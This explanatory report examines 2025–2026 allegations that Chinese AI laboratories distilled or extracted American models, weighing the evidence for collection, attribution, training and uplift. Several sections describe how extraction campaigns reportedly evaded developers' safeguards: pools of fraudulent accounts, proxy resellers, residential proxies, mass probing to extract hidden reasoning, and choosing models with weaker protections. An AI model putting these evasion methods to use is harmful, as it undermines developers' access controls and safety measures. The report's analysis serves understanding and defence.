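# Evidence and provenance records in allegations of AI model distillation and theft

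## What distillation, extraction and theft mean, and who has accused whom

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The technique is common and usually uncontroversial, because the same company owns both models. Since January 2025, however, American AI developers and the US government have accused a growing number of companies, most of them Chinese, of distilling American models without permission. The accusers have kept most of their evidence private. Several of the accused companies have published technical reports on how they built and trained their models, but they have disclosed much less about where the training data came from.

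The dispute intensified when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 seemed to rival o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI, and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, people in Washington argued intensely over whether China had found a fundamentally better approach. Another possible explanation was distillation, which would mean that part of R1's ability came from models that American companies had paid to develop.

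Much policy depends on which explanation is closer to the truth. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that observers wrongly read fast Chinese progress as proof that export controls on advanced chips have failed. It also warned that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development. Just Security favours sanctions on the Chinese companies but concedes that outsiders have trouble measuring how much any one distillation campaign adds to a model's abilities.

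### How a student trains on a teacher

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

To distil a teacher, a team collects a large set of prompts, sends each one to the teacher and stores the responses. It usually throws out the poor ones. Then it trains the student on the pairs that remain, shifting the student's weights so that, at each point in a stored response, the student gives more probability to the token the teacher produced. For a prompt x and a teacher's response made up of tokens y_1 to y_n, training lowers the sum

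L = − [log p(y_1 | x) + log p(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log p(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_(n−1))]

where p is the student's probability for each token, given the prompt and everything before it. Suppose the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", and the student gives that word a probability of 0.2. The word adds about 1.6 to the sum (using natural logarithms). Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, it adds about 0.1. Repeat this over millions of responses and the student comes to produce text much like the teacher's, including on prompts that were never in the set.

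A company can distill its own model more effectively than an outsider can, because it can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. An outsider normally gets only the finished text, and so needs a lot of it.

The teacher's outputs can also be tasks or scores, rather than answers for the student to imitate. Anthropic described campaigns that used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. It also described prompts that had Claude supply the scores by grading work against a rubric. A student trained in either way could learn a lot from the teacher while copying very little of its wording.

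Developers distil their own models mainly to save money. A smaller student model can handle many of the same requests as a large one and is cheaper to run, which is why, as Anthropic put it, the leading developers "routinely distill their own models" for customers. Competitors have a similar motive, because distillation lets them acquire an ability without repeating all the research that produced it.

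Reasoning traces are especially valuable for distillation. Many recent models write out step-by-step working before they answer, and developers often hide that working or show only a summary. If the answer to a hard mathematics problem is 42, a student trained on the answer alone has one number to reproduce, and could get it right for the wrong reasons. A trace might run to several pages, with the problem broken into parts, a false start abandoned and the result checked. In the sum above, the trace adds thousands of terms, and they cover the steps that the student needs for the next problem, which has a different answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* gives much the same reason for protecting the reasoning of the company's models: the traces contain information that the final answer leaves out, and they can help others reproduce the model's capabilities.

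### Distillation, extraction and two kinds of theft

People often use "theft" for several different acts in public arguments. Distillation is only the step of training one model on another's outputs. A company can distill without wronging anyone, for example by training a small model for phones on its own large model's answers to 100,000 customer questions.

Extraction means collecting a model's outputs in bulk to reproduce its abilities. For example, a company might open hundreds of accounts with a rival, send tens of thousands of programming tasks through them and save every reply. Extraction supplies the data for distillation, but either can happen without the other. The company might never train on the replies it saved, while a different company might train on a rival's outputs that it found in a public dataset, without opening an account.

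Weight theft means copying a model's parameter files. An intruder who breaks into a developer's servers and copies those files has the model itself, and can run it the same day on suitable hardware without any training. Insiders can also steal documents, as when an engineer about to join a competitor downloads training recipes and chip designs. The competitor then gains know-how but must still build its own model.

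Nearly all the allegations since 2025 concern distillation and extraction. OpenAI said in its most recent allegation that the operators "did not break our encryption, compromise a database" or get direct access to stored user conversations, but obtained what they wanted by manipulating their interactions with the model. Some accusers still call this theft. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has spoken of "theft via distillation", as quoted by Just Security.

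An investigator who suspects weight theft can compare the two models' weights, and a close match would be hard to explain away. A distilled student has its own weights, which may look nothing like the teacher's, so the investigator has to rely on account records, the student's behaviour, or the accused company's training records.

### How outsiders reach a closed model

A closed model is one whose weights stay on machines that its developer or a business partner controls. Customers send requests and get responses. A request and its response make up one exchange, and accusers usually state the scale of a campaign as a number of exchanges.

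The simplest route to a model is the developer's own service, either a subscription app or an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests automatically. Cloud platforms also sell access to many of the same models, as do aggregators, which offer models from many developers through a single account. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from two US security agencies and the federal police, alleged that Chinese companies used all of these routes. The agencies also said that some aggregators automatically obscure the details that would identify a user, and that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers.

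The agencies also described a grey market in "transfer stations", proxy services that resell access to a model and hide their customers, so the developer sees only the proxy's accounts. Anthropic reported one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Accusing a particular company therefore requires linking the accounts to that company, a step known as attribution.

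Terms of use at the large American developers generally bar customers from using outputs to build competing models. Regional bans exclude customers based on their location or ownership, regardless of how they intend to use the model. Anthropic, citing national security, does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A programmer in Shanghai who uses Claude through a reseller to fix a bug evades the regional ban but does not train a model. A start-up in Texas that pays for an account in its own name and distils the outputs into a rival product breaks the terms of use but no regional ban. The NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of both distillation and ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its internal software work.

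Unauthorised distillation is distillation that breaks the terms or access rules of the teacher model's owner. Anthropic calls it "illicit", OpenAI "adversarial" and the US agencies "malicious". Whether it also breaks any law is a separate question, and partly unsettled.

### The allegations, in order

- In January 2025, after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. MindStudio's *AI Model Distillation Attacks* summarises the claim as one of repeated API queries whose responses went into training a competing model. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, spoke publicly of "substantial evidence" for it.

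- On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, as reported in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). According to Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had got round its access restrictions through third-party routers that disguised the source.

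- The same week Google reported attempts to clone its Gemini models, one of which involved more than 100,000 requests. It blamed companies and researchers in search of a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

- On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

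- On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he blamed mostly China-based actors; ASIS International quoted his claim that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

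- In June 2026 Anthropic told US senators and White House officials that operators linked to Qwen, the AI laboratory of the Chinese conglomerate Alibaba, had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, noted that Anthropic had not previously named a major Chinese technology conglomerate.

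- In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using unauthorised distillation to build one particular model, Kimi K3. By 27 July Beijing had made a charge of its own, that American companies train their models on Chinese ones' outputs, the subject of Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

- On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

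- On 9 September China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reported the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique which American companies use too, and its threat of countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies.

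- On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of Claude that included a chapter on distillation. It accused seven China-based laboratories, among them Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station's news site. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives the figure for Alibaba: over 151 million exchanges between May and July. That period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two totals can't simply be added.

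- On 30 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which it had first observed in early July. The company tied individuals associated with Moonshot to parts of the campaign, as Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, put its scale at 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts.

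The accusers made these charges to lawmakers, officials and the public, none of whom can demand the other side's records the way a court can. The American developers and their partners have the account logs, while the companies they accuse have the training records, if anyone kept them. What should an accuser have to show, and to whom, and what should the accused be able to show in reply?

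## The separate claims inside an allegation

"They distilled our model" sounds like one accusation. It contains five, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Collection: someone gathered the model's outputs in bulk. The model's developer has most of the evidence, in its account and request logs. Cloud platforms and resellers have logs of the traffic that went through them.
2. Attribution: a particular organisation was behind the collection. The developer has network addresses, payment details and timing. Proxy services know who their customers were, and the accused company knows what it bought.
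3. Authorisation: the access, or what the company did with the outputs, broke the owner's rules. Terms of use are public, so outsiders can judge this fairly well once they know the facts.
4. Training: the company used those outputs to train a particular model. Outsiders can look for signs of the teacher in the finished model, but only the company has the training data and the logs of the training runs.
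5. Effect: the training materially improved the model, or caused some harm. The best evidence of improvement would be a second model, built the same way but without the outputs. Only the accused company could build it, and it has little reason to.

### Why proof of one claim does not carry over

Anthropic combined most of these claims in February 2026, when it accused three laboratories of campaigns "to illicitly extract Claude’s capabilities to improve their own models". It said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. That confidence is about who sent the requests and does not extend to what happened to the replies, since any training took place on machines that Anthropic does not control.

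Even strong evidence for each claim leaves doubt about the allegation as a whole. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of collection, 90% sure of attribution given collection, and 90% sure of each later claim given the ones before it. The probability that all five claims are true is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. And 90% is probably too high for training and effect, where the accuser usually has the least evidence.

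Exchange counts are mainly evidence of collection, and even then a single count can include exchanges used for different purposes. In its September report, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and had passed off Claude's answers as those of its Kimi models. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges. Any it did not save were used to answer customers but not to train a model. Anthropic also attributed over 3 million exchanges in ten days to Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, and said that most of them were used to clean up reasoning traces that Zhipu had already extracted. Attribution can be imprecise too. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking an account to Alibaba does not show that every exchange on it was Alibaba's.

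Occasionally the accuser can see evidence of the training itself. Anthropic said that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, evidence of training passed through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic also named three versions of Qwen (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) as products of Alibaba's campaign. It did not explain how it knew, but it said that Alibaba used Claude to work on its internal infrastructure for model development, which may have given Anthropic similar evidence.

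The accused companies' technical reports are limited evidence, because using the word "distillation" is not an admission. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found the method throughout the year's reports, including those for DeepSeek-V4, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Z.AI's GLM-5. The teacher models in those reports are mostly the developer's own. For example, a laboratory trains one specialist model in mathematics and another in code, then distils them into a single student.

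A lawsuit might reveal the training records, but *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic had not announced one when it made the allegation in February.

### Six hard cases

Some of the five claims can be true while others are false, most clearly in cases that an accuser might describe as distillation or that an accused company might offer as an innocent explanation.

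| What the company did | Collection | Attribution | Breach of rules | Training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated a rival's model without training on it | Yes | Yes | Depends on terms and region | No | No gain from training |
| Bought transcripts from a reseller and trained on them | Yes, by the reseller | For the purchase only | Likely for the reseller, arguable for the buyer | Yes | Possible |
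| Picked up a rival's outputs in a web crawl | Not from the model itself | For the crawl only | Usually hard to show | Yes, if they stayed in the data | Possible, hard to isolate |
| Had an employee who collected outputs alone | Yes | To the person, not yet the company | Yes, if the terms forbid it | Unproven | Unproven |
| Distilled a model whose licence allows it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Possible |
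| Used a rival's coding assistant to write training software | Not for training data | Yes | Depends on terms and region | Not on the outputs themselves | Possible, through faster work |

Evaluation is routine and can produce a lot of traffic. When the American company Cognition released its coding model SWE-2, it published the model's scores on four coding tests beside those of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). An evaluator who made four attempts at each of 500 programming tasks, with 75 requests to the model per attempt, would generate 150,000 exchanges, the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The count alone therefore can't distinguish evaluation from distillation. The content of the requests is better evidence. Anthropic said that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already completed, which few evaluations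 need.

Purchased transcripts separate the collector from the trainer. Anthropic alleged that SenseTime bought exchanges from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. The account logs in such a case lead to the intermediary. The evidence against the buyer would be an invoice and a data file, and neither is in Anthropic's possession. The buyer might also argue that it never agreed to Anthropic's terms, at least for those exchanges, because it never had the accounts. (SenseTime could not easily say that of its direct use of Claude.)

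A developer can unintentionally collect a rival model's outputs when it crawls the web. In the essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra doubts Microsoft's statement that one of its recent models learned to reason from scratch, because reasoning traces are now "plastered all over the internet". A developer whose training data includes such traces has trained on another model's outputs but may not know it. If an accuser finds signs of its model in the student, it has some evidence that the student was trained on its model's outputs, but no evidence that the developer collected them through the accuser's service.

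If a lone employee collected the outputs, an allegation against the company needs evidence connecting that person's work to it. Anthropic said that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to "specific researchers". *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, guessed that a small team was responsible and that much of DeepSeek's training organisation did not know about it. Evidence that the company paid for the accounts, or that the outputs were in the training data for a released model, would strengthen the case against DeepSeek itself. For Moonshot, Anthropic said that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, which makes the lone-employee explanation harder to believe but does not show which model was trained on the outputs.

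The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). An open licence can make a project authorised. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Sequoia describes this as a legal path. For such a project, every claim in an allegation of distillation could be true except the claim that it breached the terms of use.

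Licences get more complicated when one model is built from another. Cognition built SWE-2 by continuing to train Kimi K3 from its released weights, and the White House alleges that K3 came from unauthorised distillation. If that is right, a test might find signs of an American teacher model in SWE-2 even if Cognition never trained on that teacher's outputs.

The coding assistant is the hardest of these to classify. If Claude writes a program that schedules jobs across a company's chips, the student never trains on Claude's output. But Anthropic also said that Alibaba used Claude to develop reinforcement learning environments, which contain the tasks a model practises on and the checks that score it. This code shapes what the student learns, even if the student is never trained to imitate it. "Used Claude for AI research" could therefore cover anything from writing ordinary office software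 to producing a large part of a training set, and anyone making the allegation should specify which.

### How much distillation adds

The disputed quantity is how much better, if at all, the accused company's model is than it would have been if the same team had spent the same time and computing power without the teacher model. Nobody has published that difference for any of the accused companies' leading models. Experiments on smaller models give some idea of it, but it depends heavily on how capable the student model already was.

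A weak student model can gain a lot from training on a stronger model's traces. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on traces from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3.4%. The traces helped much less on the harder MATH problems, where the student scored between 12% and 16%, compared with 11% from questions and answers alone. Much of the GSM8K gain probably came from learning to write out its working, which any leading developer's model already does.

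The gain from distillation can vanish when the student model is already strong. *DistillGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 68.4% on 500 mathematics problems before distillation from a larger Qwen model and 67.8% afterward. When the researchers trained the student on the teacher's answers without the reasoning, it scored 31.4%. The teacher and student came from the same family, which may explain why distillation did not help. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every harvested exchange benefits whoever harvested it.

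For models nearer the frontier, *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, offers the best general estimate of how much compute distillation saves. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models, they matched models with several times more pre-training compute on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and more than a hundred times more on MATH. (Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, mostly on general text.) Epoch AI distrusted such different results, so it looked for cases that covered a broader range of abilities. One was Olmo 3, an American open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of its recipe. Epoch AI "weakly" concluded that distillation might reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

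A several-fold saving would matter a great deal to a company short of chips, but it would still leave a gap in compute spending. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Sources also disagree about what kind of distillation the R1 evidence concerns. Epoch AI describes it as training on the teacher's full probabilities, while *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* describes it as ordinary fine-tuning on R1's text. Only fine-tuning on text would be a fair comparison for what an outsider could do.

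Sceptics think the main gains come from reinforcement learning. The Zyphra essay argues that developers mostly use distilled data as a starting point, and that the large jumps in ability come from this later stage, where another model's text is a poor substitute for the student's own attempts. DeepSeek showed in the original R1 paper that a model could learn to reason by reinforcement learning with no distilled examples, although this was less efficient and the result was, in the essay's phrase, "slightly wonky". Zyphra also distils other companies' models, so the author has first-hand experience of the practice and perhaps some sympathy for it.

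The argument is good against the idea that Chinese progress would stop without American teacher models. It is weaker against the campaigns Anthropic described in September, because a teacher model can help with reinforcement learning without supplying any attempts for the student to copy. The essay names the real bottlenecks in reinforcement learning as varied practice environments and reliable checks on answers. Anthropic said the accused companies got these, among other things, from Claude. It said Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and Xiaomi had it reconstruct developers' working environments from transcripts.

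*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes conflicting results on whether distillation or reinforcement learning, used alone, does more for reasoning. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes experiments that varied the teacher's role. The student could consult a closed adviser model during training but had to work alone in the test. Averaged over five types of task, the full method reached a success rate of 59.8. A student that learned from its own verified successes, without the adviser, reached 52.1, so the adviser added 7.7 points. A student that only imitated the adviser's responses reached 55.4. These results suggest that a good teacher helps, but that how the student uses it matters about as much.

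The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* argues for a larger effect. It describes step-by-step reasoning as the most expensive capability to build and finds evidence in the Chinese research literature of a deliberate effort to distil it. This is good evidence of what some researchers wanted to obtain, but much weaker evidence of how much they got.

Benchmark scores can't establish how much of a model's ability came from distillation. The White House said in its April memo that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on selected tests. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) supports the general point that a student may keep its teacher's headline score and lose other abilities. Lebovic (2026) replied to the White House in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if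 they're distilled* that its claim no longer consistently holds, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. If a student beats its teacher at something, that is a reason to look for other sources of the ability, such as reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule out a large contribution from the teacher.

### How many exchanges are a lot

For training, the number of usable tokens matters more than the number of exchanges. An estimate of usable tokens is the number of exchanges times the new tokens per exchange times the share that the company keeps.

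Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February campaigns by MiniMax and Moonshot. That could be too high because a coding agent typically resends the earlier conversation with each request, so the same text may appear in dozens of exchanges. The low estimate below therefore assumes 1,000 new tokens per exchange, of which the company keeps half. The high estimate assumes 25,000 tokens, all of which the company keeps.

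| Campaign, as counted by Anthropic | Exchanges | Low estimate (tokens) | High estimate (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | 75 million | 3.75 billion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 6 billion | 303 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 76 billion | 3.8 trillion |

For comparison, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models, by Epoch AI's calculation, and Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion, according to Interconnects. DeepSeek's February total falls below both, even on the high estimate, and Interconnects judged that it would have a negligible effect on the company's next model. Alibaba's total is nearly four times the Olmo 3 set even on the low estimate, but it still looks small beside pre-training data. If a large model pre-trains on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption and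 not a figure for Qwen, Alibaba's total would be between 0.25% and 13% of that.

The largest campaigns could have supplied enough data for a whole fine-tuning stage several times over, while the smallest could not have contributed much by volume. But volume is a crude measure of a campaign's effect, because a short grade from Claude uses few tokens and might steer a student's training more than a long transcript does. Interconnects also points out that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse.

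### Anthropic's own research on uplift

Anthropic has a more direct argument for a large effect. It wrote in September that "in our own research" distillation "can deliver significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested. It cited no study and gave no figures. "Fewer" is hard to interpret because the campaigns in that report ranged from about 400,000 exchanges for Xiaomi to 151 million for Alibaba. Finding significant uplift with 300,000 exchanges would support a much stronger conclusion than finding it with 100 million.

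Anthropic published part of its research in October, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). 许 (2026) reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, for a Chinese financial news site, that a student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. One trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. This comparison supports Anthropic's decision to hide the full traces, but it measures only the 8.6-point advantage of full traces over summaries. The uplift from distillation is the student's score after training minus its score before, and both of these scores were measured after training. A student that started at 70% would have gained about 10 points from the full traces, and one that started at 40% would have gained about 40.

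For others to weigh the September claim as evidence, Anthropic would need to publish the student's starting score, its size, the number of exchanges, and a comparison in which the same student is trained on other data with the same compute. Academics already train small students on Claude's traces, as in *The Distillation Game*, so they could then try to reproduce the result. Without those details, the claim is testimony from a well-informed party with an interest in the answer. Anthropic owns the teacher, so it can run this experiment better than almost anyone, but it also competes with the companies it accuses and has used the allegations to argue for export controls. Even full publication would not establish what distillation did for Qwen, because the experiment only tests what it can do for the student Anthropic chose.

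It may soon be possible to test indirectly how much Claude's outputs mattered. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. If the outputs were as important as Anthropic believes, the accused companies' next models should improve more slowly than their earlier ones did, other things being equal. But other things may not stay equal, because according to 许, Anthropic itself warned that distillers can move to models with weaker protection.

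### Harm that does not depend on a better model

Some alleged harms don't depend on the student model improving, or even being trained. Anthropic said that the requests Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude included live passwords, internal company documents and surveillance data, apparently without their customers' knowledge. If that is true, those customers suffered a breach of confidence when the companies forwarded the requests, whatever they did with the answers. Some of the evidence is in Anthropic's logs, and the affected customers could confirm it.

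The safety argument does depend on training. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, presents distillation as a safety issue. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with biological or cyber attacks even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either subject. If a company releases its model's weights, outsiders can test, without anyone's logs, whether the model helps with dangerous requests. A bad result would show that the model lacks adequate safeguards, but a company can neglect safety training whether or not it distils. To blame distillation for the danger, an accuser also has to show that the teacher's outputs gave the model abilities it would otherwise have lacked.

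## Tracing accounts and traffic to a company

A developer that notices strange traffic can see the accounts behind it, many of them registered under false names. To accuse a company, it has to work out which accounts belong together, who runs them, and whose requests they carry. The operator may not be the sender, because a transfer station can run thousands of accounts for many customers at once.

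### Spotting a pattern

Repetition is often the first clue of distillation. In February Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen many times, which told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but Anthropic treats it as a sign of distillation when variations arrive tens of thousands of times, through hundreds of coordinated accounts, and all target the same narrow ability.

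Many honest customers send repetitive traffic. A company that builds a tutoring app on Claude attaches the same instructions to every request, and with 50,000 pupils it could easily send them several hundred thousand times a week. Coding tools do the same, so two unconnected programmers may send requests that begin with the same several pages of text. Repetition is therefore weak evidence unless the model's developer also finds that someone has spread the work over many accounts made to look unrelated. A distiller can hide the repetition by having a cheap model reword each prompt.

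Attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning are harder to explain as innocent use. Anthropic's September report described a laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning, and then built a larger campaign on the few techniques that worked. A security researcher might run the same kind of test. According to Johnson, outside researchers told OpenAI in August about a weakness similar to the one exploited in the July campaign against its models. But a researcher has little reason to continue at scale once the weakness is clear, so the larger campaign is better evidence than the test.

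### Grouping the accounts

The developer next looks for signs that different accounts have the same operator. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic cited identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that software was spreading one workload across many accounts.

A university course could produce all of these signs. Two hundred students might open accounts in the same week on the same campus network, pay with the department's card, and send nearly the same exercise on the evening it is due. Anthropic said that fraudsters often exploit educational accounts and that it had tightened its checks on them, so it is presumably familiar with this problem. More detailed records would help distinguish a course from a single operator. For example, if one account stops at task 4,117 of a numbered series and another starts at task 4,118, the same operator almost certainly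 controls both.

Grouping can also go wrong when there are many accounts to compare. Suppose a developer compares 5,000 accounts with one another, using a test that wrongly links two unrelated accounts once in a million comparisons. There are about 12.5 million pairs of accounts, so the developer should expect about 12 false links. Even one false link can merge two large, unrelated groups, because if the test links account A to B and B to C, a simple grouping method puts all three together. Requiring two different kinds of match, such as a shared card and a shared task list, would remove most of these errors.

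A careful operator tries to leave nothing that links its accounts to the company. Anthropic said that Alibaba used one set of nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary household connections. Some honest customers also use virtual cards and disposable addresses for privacy, but thousands of accounts that do all three and send similar requests are much more suspicious than any one of those accounts alone.

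Dividing exchanges by accounts gives a rough idea of how the alleged campaigns worked:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported by Anthropic in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba, in Anthropic's June letter | Nearly 25,000 | Nearly 29 million | About 1,160 |
| Alibaba at its peak, in Anthropic's September report | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million a day | About 860 a day |
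| Moonshot's forwarding of customer requests, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | Over 3 million | About 11,000 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 270 |
| OpenAI's campaign on 24 and 25 July | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer than six exchanges a day each, which many ordinary users exceed in a morning. Anthropic could not have found those accounts by looking for heavy users. That method would not have worked for the OpenAI campaign either, because each account sent only about four suspicious requests over two days. Zhipu's 273 accounts each averaged about one exchange every 80 seconds, day and night, if they carried all the traffic that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu in that period. That rate suggests automation, but the account of any business that runs several coding agents around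 the clock would also look automated.

### Putting a name to the accounts

An IP address identifies the internet connection that a request came from, and public registries list which organisation holds each block of addresses. Requests from a laboratory's office network would be good evidence against the laboratory, but a distiller can easily avoid using its own network. Anthropic said that most of Moonshot's accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If a distiller uses a residential proxy, the address belongs to a household that knows nothing about the requests.

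An IP address can also point to the wrong company. Alibaba rents out servers through its cloud business, so a request from an address registered to Alibaba could come from any of its cloud customers, including a reseller. In February, Anthropic listed "IP address correlation" among its grounds for attribution but did not say what it had correlated. Addresses shared between accounts would help to group them, but only a match with addresses that a laboratory controls would help to identify the laboratory.

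Payment records have the same limitation. Shared cards suggest that the accounts attributed to DeepSeek belonged together, but do not connect them to DeepSeek unless the company or its staff paid the bill. The name on an account may also be a victim's. Anthropic said that proxy services open accounts with stolen cards and often use stolen API keys, the credentials that give a customer's software access to the service. An investigator who relied only on a stolen key would accuse the business it was stolen from.

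Anthropic based its most specific claims on request metadata, which is the information that accompanies a request besides the prompt, such as the time, the software that sent it and any identifiers the software attached. It said it traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It did not say which details matched, and the strength of the evidence depends heavily on them. An email address at the accused company's domain that the user had to confirm would be strong evidence, while a username would be much weaker.

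A single username match between an account and a company's employee is weak evidence when an investigator checks many accounts. Suppose a company has 50 senior staff with public profiles, and the chance that an unrelated account carries a given staff member's username is one in 100,000. An investigator who checks 24,000 accounts against all 50 names should expect about 12 matches by chance, so a handful scattered across unrelated accounts would mean little. Ten matches within one group of 300 accounts would be very hard to explain as coincidence, since the expected number there is 0.15.

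The sender's software also supplies some of the metadata, so a sender can change it. Someone who wanted to frame Moonshot could put its chief scientist's name in a few thousand requests. This seems unlikely in a long campaign whose operators were trying to stay hidden, but the possibility is a reason to prefer details that the developer recorded itself.

The content of the requests may be the best evidence, because people who hide their IP addresses still paste their work into the model. Some of Anthropic's September claims are hard to explain unless it read such material. It said that Zhipu employees gave up on Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". An IP address can't reveal a motive, so presumably the employees discussed their plans with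 Claude or gave it documents that described them.

Anthropic also said that DeepSeek chose which of its customers' requests to forward to Claude by looking for text strings showing that a customer was using certain coding tools. Anthropic's logs would ordinarily contain the requests that arrived but not the rule used to select them. Anthropic may have seen DeepSeek's code, or tags DeepSeek had left in the requests, but it did not say how it learned the rule.

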